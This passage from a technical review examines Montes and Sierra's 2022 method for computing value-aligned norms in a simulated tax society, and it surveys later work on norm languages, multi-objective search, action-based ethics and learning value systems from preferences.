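All four solutions improve both equality and fairness over the baseline without norms. The equality solution raises fairness by 0.31, from −0.59 to −0.28. That is still a poor score, and on average 3.6 of the ten evaders finish in the poorest group, compared with two at the start. Montes and Sierra call the two values very incompatible under this solution, and in 2021 they described the pursuit of equality as detrimental to fairness. The conflict lies in how much of one value the designer gives up by optimising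 only for the other. Relative alignment, which subtracts the baseline, would show this better than the raw scores do.

The missing 0.05 may arise because the Shapley values are right and the printed 0.66 for the combined solution is a little too high, as can happen when a search keeps the best of many noisy scores. If equality and fairness vary independently from one simulated history to the next, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. In the table, this holds to within 0.01 for the equality and fairness solutions. For the combined solution, however, 0.71 × 0.88 is about 0.62, well below 0.66. Subtracting the hand-calculated baseline of −0.20 from 0.62 gives a gain of 0.82, close to the 0.83 that the Shapley values add up to.

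A designer who merges several values into one score may want that score to reflect their compatibility. Montes and Sierra say that a merged score preserves compatibility if its alignment is also at least d. The product they use fails this test for every solution except the one for equality, since multiplying two positive scores below 1 gives a number smaller than either. They state that linear combinations always pass, which is too broad. A weighted average passes, because an average of numbers that are all at least d is itself at least d. But equality minus fairness is also a linear combination, and it scores zero under the last solution in the table, where both values score 0.74.

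### The compatibility-maximising normative system

The search behind that last row looks for the normative system whose lowest alignment with any of the chosen values is as high as possible:

N‡ = argmax min Algn(N, v)

Here the minimum is over the values v and the maximum over the normative systems N. The result scores 0.74 on both values. Montes and Sierra remark that nothing in the search required the two scores to be equal, but one would expect them to be. If fairness were higher than equality, a small change that gave up some fairness for more equality would raise the minimum, which is what the search maximises. The equal scores correspond to different outcomes, a Gini index of 0.13 and between eight and nine of the ten evaders in the poorest group. The designer judged these outcomes equally good when writing the two formulas.

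This solution has the highest fine of the four, at 85%, and a detection rate of 45%, yet it scores lower for fairness than the combined solution, which detects only 31% of evaders per round. Montes and Sierra take this as further evidence that measures aimed only at evaders aren't what punishes them. The difference may instead come from the tax rates. The compatibility solution taxes group 4 at only 33%, so an evader caught there loses about 61% of its wealth in tax and surcharge, whereas the same evader would lose everything under the combined solution.

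Montes and Sierra point out that searching for the most compatible norms differs from grading each final state by its worse score and then running the ordinary search. Suppose a normative system leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. One scores 1 for equality and 0 for fairness, and the other scores 0 and 1. Each value averages 0.5, so the compatibility is 0.5. The worse score is 0 in both outcomes, so its average is 0. A compatibility search can therefore return norms under which no outcome is both equal and fair. A designer who needs both at once should average the worse scores instead.

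Montes and Sierra also compare their solution to Pareto optimality, which means that no alternative does better on one value without doing worse on another. They describe a weaker condition, which economists call weak Pareto optimality and which requires only that no other normative system does better on every value at once. A true maximum of compatibility always meets this condition, because a system that did better on every value would also have a higher minimum score. But another system may still do better on one value and no worse on the others. A system that scored 0.74 for equality and 0.80 for fairness would be preferable to one that scored 0.74 for both, but the search would treat them as equal. Weak Pareto optimality also does not guarantee the highest compatibility. If the equality solution really had the highest possible equality score, no other system could beat it on both values,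 but its compatibility would still be −0.28.

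## How later work replaced the method's assumptions (2022–2026)

The 2022 method requires a designer to specify in advance the list of norms, a single formula for each value and how the agents behave. Researchers have since relaxed these requirements one or two at a time, starting with the fixed list of norms.

### Norms that a designer can add and remove

In the tax model, a norm is a group of numbers, and the simulation code determines what they do. A designer who wants to exempt some agents from the tax has to rewrite the code and repeat the whole search. *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework* (Montes, Osman and Sierra, 2022) presents the Action Situation Language, a more flexible way to write norms.

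The language takes its structure from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's framework, in which physical conditions, community attributes and rules determine how people interact. A designer describes all three in machine-readable form. Every rule has the form "if (condition) then (consequence) where (constraints)" and a priority number, which is 0 for the default rules. When two rules conflict, the one with the higher priority prevails, so a designer can add or remove an exception without changing the lower-priority rules.

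A program turns this description into a game tree. Each branch is a possible action or chance event, and each end point is an outcome. Once the designer has stated what every outcome is worth to every agent, the program works backwards from the end of the tree to find a Nash equilibrium. The probability P(z) of an outcome z is the product of the probabilities of the branches that lead to it. Montes then computes alignment as

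Algn(N, v) = Σ P(z) × f_v(z)

where the sum runs over all outcomes. As in the 2022 method, this is the expected grade of the final state, but the probabilities now depend on how self-interested agents would respond to the norms.

The tax model shows how much this can matter. Under the equality solution, the authorities catch an evader 44% of the time and impose a fine of 61% of the tax. If the fine is added to the tax, an evader expects to pay 0.44 × 1.61, or about 71%, of what an honest agent pays. If the agents cared only about their money in the current round, all 200 would evade. Montes and Sierra cap detection at 50% and the fine at 100%, so no allowed setting would make honesty cheaper than evasion.

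Game trees grow quickly, however. If 200 agents each chose between paying and evading, a single round would have 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations of choices. Montes's examples are much smaller, such as one with two fishers competing for a spot. The agents in these examples also pursue only their payoffs, so their values don't affect what they do.

Montes concedes that nobody had connected the new language, the Action Situation Language, to a tool that automatically searches for the best-aligned norms. She and her colleagues had instead tried every candidate rule, which works for a handful of rules but not for twelve numbers that can each take any value in a range. The language therefore makes it easier to add a new kind of rule than the 2022 method does, but it is less suited to tuning a number such as a tax rate.

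### Several values and several groups

Riad and colleagues kept the numerical norms and the agents' fixed behaviour, but replaced the single target with several goals. In their version of the tax model, the government and four of the five wealth groups (all but group 2) each have their own goal. The last column of the table gives the equality score of the solution they selected as best for each goal.

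| Who holds the goal | Goal | Equality score |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Equality | 1.00 |
| Group 1 (poorest) | A low tax rate for group 1 | −0.23 |
| Group 3 | Fairness | 0.76 |
| Group 4 | A large gain relative to the common fund | −0.49 |
| Group 5 (richest) | A large share of all wealth | −0.60 |

In the last row, group 5 owns 99.9% of the wealth. The equality score is consistent with this, since the Gini index is 0.8 when a fifth of the population owns all the wealth in equal shares.

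Riad and colleagues use evolutionary algorithms to look for a set of trade-offs instead of merging the goals into one score. No solution in the set is better than another on every goal. They ran four algorithms 30 times each and compared them mainly by hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible scores the solutions cover. With only equality and fairness as goals, NSGA-II did best, at 0.90. With all five goals, it came last, at 0.32, and MOEA/DD led with 0.39.

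With two goals, the solution that is best for fairness also has an equality score of 0.9999. Riad and colleagues explain that making evaders poor barely affects overall inequality because there are so few of them. The formulas allow both scores to be close to 1 if everyone owns nearly the same amount and the evaders own slightly less than the rest. The conflict that Montes and Sierra found between the two values must therefore come from the norms available to them or from their search, not from how the values are defined.

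The fairness scores are unreliable. The formula can't give a result above 1, but the May 2023 version of the paper lists scores as high as 7. The equality scores don't have this problem.

The design also has the odd consequence that an agent acquires new values when it gets richer, because goals belong to wealth groups and agents change groups as their wealth changes. Three of the five goals are also closer to a group's material interests than to moral values. The search therefore resembles bargaining between taxpayers, but without any negotiation. It produces a set of solutions, and a decision-maker still has to choose one by deciding which goals matter most. Riad and colleagues suggest that a future program could recommend a choice. They worked from the 2021 conference paper, so they didn't compare their set of solutions with the 2022 compatibility search, which makes that choice automatically.

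### Judging the action or the outcome

All the work so far in this section grades norms by their outcomes. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, by Serramia and colleagues (2023), starts from actions instead. For each value, one function rates how good or bad an action is, and a second uses this rating to calculate how far a norm promotes the value, depending on how the norm regulates the action. The rest is an optimisation problem, as in their 2018 and 2020 papers, but people no longer have to state directly how well each norm supports each value.

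This approach needs no simulation. A host that can't predict how the agents on its platform will behave can still say that fraud is dishonest and that a ban on fraud therefore promotes honesty. It also suits people who think some acts are wrong regardless of their results. Under the 2022 fairness formula, permanently ruining an evader counts in a norm's favour, but someone who rates actions could object to the ruin itself.

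Montes argues instead that no norm is moral in itself, and that a norm is aligned with a value only to the extent that its effects are. One can therefore test a norm's alignment by putting the norm into force, in reality or in a simulation, and looking at the results. For example, a method that rates actions may give a high score to an unenforced fine for tax evasion, because tax evasion is the right action to condemn, but a simulation would show that the fine changes nothing.

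The choice between judging outcomes and judging actions depends largely on which input is easier to get right. Judging outcomes requires a good model of how agents respond to norms, while judging actions requires moral ratings that hold across situations. Most researchers who build values into software agents have chosen to judge outcomes, according to Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

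### Norms through another agent's eyes

In the last step of her thesis, completed in November 2023, Montes lets an agent judge norms by the values it believes another agent holds. This is meant to help agents negotiate, because a proposal is more likely to be accepted if it also suits the other side.

Suppose Alice wants to know how Bob would judge a set of rules. She builds the game tree and predicts the outcomes as before. For each outcome, she then temporarily replaces her own beliefs with those she attributes to Bob, including his formula for the value, and computes the grade. She can repeat the step to estimate what Bob thinks she thinks. The payoffs and the predicted behaviour remain her own, so she doesn't consider that Bob may expect the game to go differently.

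Montes tries this on the two fishers, who may fight over a spot under the default rules. One alternative gives the spot to whoever arrives first. Another lets Alice announce a spot in advance and keep it if she goes there. The table shows the total alignment with five values: equality, achievement, power, benevolence and conformity.

| Rules | Alice's total | Her estimate of Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
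| Default | 1.09 | −0.57 |
| First to arrive | 0.09 | −0.73 |
| First to announce | 3.84 | 0.13 |

Alice should therefore propose the announcement rule, which comes first in both columns. But the simple sum gives all five values the same weight. The announcement rule scores −0.87 on Bob's supposed measure of achievement, because Alice always gets the better spot. Its score of 1 for benevolence, because nobody fights, offsets this. If achievement counted double for Bob, the rule's total would fall to −0.74, making it the worst of the three for him.

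The equality score in Alice's total for the announcement rule also looks wrong. She scores 1 for achievement under that rule, so she gets the full value of the best spot. Equality is 0 on Bob's supposed formula, so he gets half as much as she does. Alice's own formula then gives an equality score of 0.67, but the thesis reports 0.84. The announcement rule remains far ahead for her with either score.

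Montes did not develop a negotiation strategy. Montes wrote Alice's beliefs about Bob's opinions by hand, and the example contains no real Bob to check them against. In practice, an agent would need a source for such beliefs, and the most obvious one is the choices of other people or agents.

### Learning values from choices

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses a Swiss survey in which 388 travellers each chose nine times between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assume that the values of time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort guided the choices.

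For each value v, a neural network gives every route e a score A_v(e). All travellers share these scores but differ in how much weight they put on each value. The weights add up to 1, and a route's total score A(e) is the weighted sum of its three scores. The probability that a traveller prefers route e to route e′ is

p = exp A(e) / (exp A(e) + exp A(e′))

Two routes with equal totals each have a 50% chance, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%.

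The method sorts travellers into groups, each with one set of weights. It assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best fit that traveller's choices, adjusts the weights and the networks to fit the new groups, and repeats. An outer search randomly changes some solutions so that the method doesn't settle too early on a poor one. The method aims for groups that represent their members well but disagree with each other.

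One set of weights accounted for 80.7% of the average traveller's choices, and three sets accounted for 84.5%. The largest group, about 262 people, cared almost only about comfort. A group of about 88 put 70% of the weight on time, and the remaining 38 or so put 89% on cost. The method had no information about why people were travelling, but business travellers made up 23% of the time-conscious group and only 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers were about twice as common in the cost-conscious group as in the sample, but that is only about six people.

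The gain from using three groups is modest, and two groups scored slightly better on the researchers' own index. They preferred three because two represented people hardly better than one. A model that could ignore time, cost and comfort accounted for about 96% of people's choices, so explaining the choices through these three values considerably reduced accuracy.

The method removes less of the designer's influence than its title suggests. The researchers, not the travellers, generated the comparisons of which route was more comfortable or more efficient. They defined time efficiency as a shorter trip, for example, and the networks learned to reproduce their comparisons. The networks had some freedom only with comfort. They could rank two routes either way if one had fewer changes but longer intervals between trains, which happened in 28% of cases. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect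 that this freedom is why comfort received nearly all the weight in the single-group model. If so, the learned "comfort" may partly reflect other things that influenced the travellers.

The results are scores and weights, not norms, but they could help with the 2022 method, whose designer has to write the semantics function by hand. People could compare pairs of wealth distributions and say which is more equal, and a network trained on their answers could replace the Gini formula. But train journeys are easier to compare than whole societies, and the survey doesn't show whether people's answers about societies would be consistent enough.

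Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the approach in 2026 to agents that make a series of decisions. Their method represents each value as a separate reward and infers the rewards and their weights from either comparisons between courses of action or demonstrations. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The learned rewards can guide how an agent chooses its actions in each situation, but they don't determine which norms a designer should impose. Demonstrations are also ambiguous, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a driver who takes the motorway may value speed or safety.

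### Values and norms that change together

Even a perfectly learned value system may become outdated as people's values change. The 2022 method then needs new formulas and a new search, but it has no way to detect when they are due. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) make this the central problem of *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*. They study systems in which people and organisations act through software agents, and say that such a system is in equilibrium when its norms agree with its members' values. The alignment equilibrium of 2020 instead concerned agents' strategies under fixed norms.

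Equilibrium can break down because members join or leave, because technology or law changes, or because people discover what they value only when they have to act on it. For example, a vaccination requirement may remain in force after the pandemic that justified it has ended. Ajmeri and colleagues propose that the organisation revise its norms and that members reflect on their values. Reflection may change members' priorities or make them aware of priorities they already had.

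Both processes need a measure of disagreement between values and norms. Counting violations isn't enough, because people may obey a norm out of belief in it or fear of its penalties. Timing matters too, because norms that change too slowly become irrelevant and norms that change too quickly prevent people from coordinating. Ajmeri and colleagues want models that identify two thresholds, one at which a shift in values forces norms to change and one at which a norm lastingly changes people's values.

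The second threshold allows values to move towards norms, so an organisation could reach equilibrium by leaving a bad norm in place until people accept it. A measure of agreement alone would count this as a success. Fixed values avoid this problem. Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to respect people's autonomy and to involve them where necessary. They also argue that it would be worse if members never reconsidered their values, because the organisation would have to keep adjusting its norms to passing demands or make them ever more rigid and complicated.

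Their paper is a research agenda without experiments. The agenda includes a search for changes to norms that reduce their disagreement with values, which is close to what Montes and Sierra built, although the paper doesn't cite them. A search that had to run repeatedly in a live system would need much less computation than one that simulates millions of histories.

### Who has taken up the method

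Other researchers have adopted the 2022 method's way of grading states more readily than its search for norms. In her later work, Montes kept the semantics function, which does this grading, and replaced nearly everything else. The two papers on learning value systems cite the 2022 paper for the same idea. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also point to a healthcare study in which Montes, Sierra and others learn such functions from user studies instead of leaving them to a designer.

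Of these later works, only that of Riad and colleagues continues the search for numerical norms. It uses the same toy tax system, so it doesn't show how the method would perform in another setting. Much of the other uptake comes from connected research groups. Montes and her co-authors in Barcelona and the Madrid group that wrote the learning papers were both funded by the same Spanish project, VAE. Anyone can download the 2022 code, but a new user has to program how each norm changes the society before the search can start. None of these works applies the method to a real platform or public policy.
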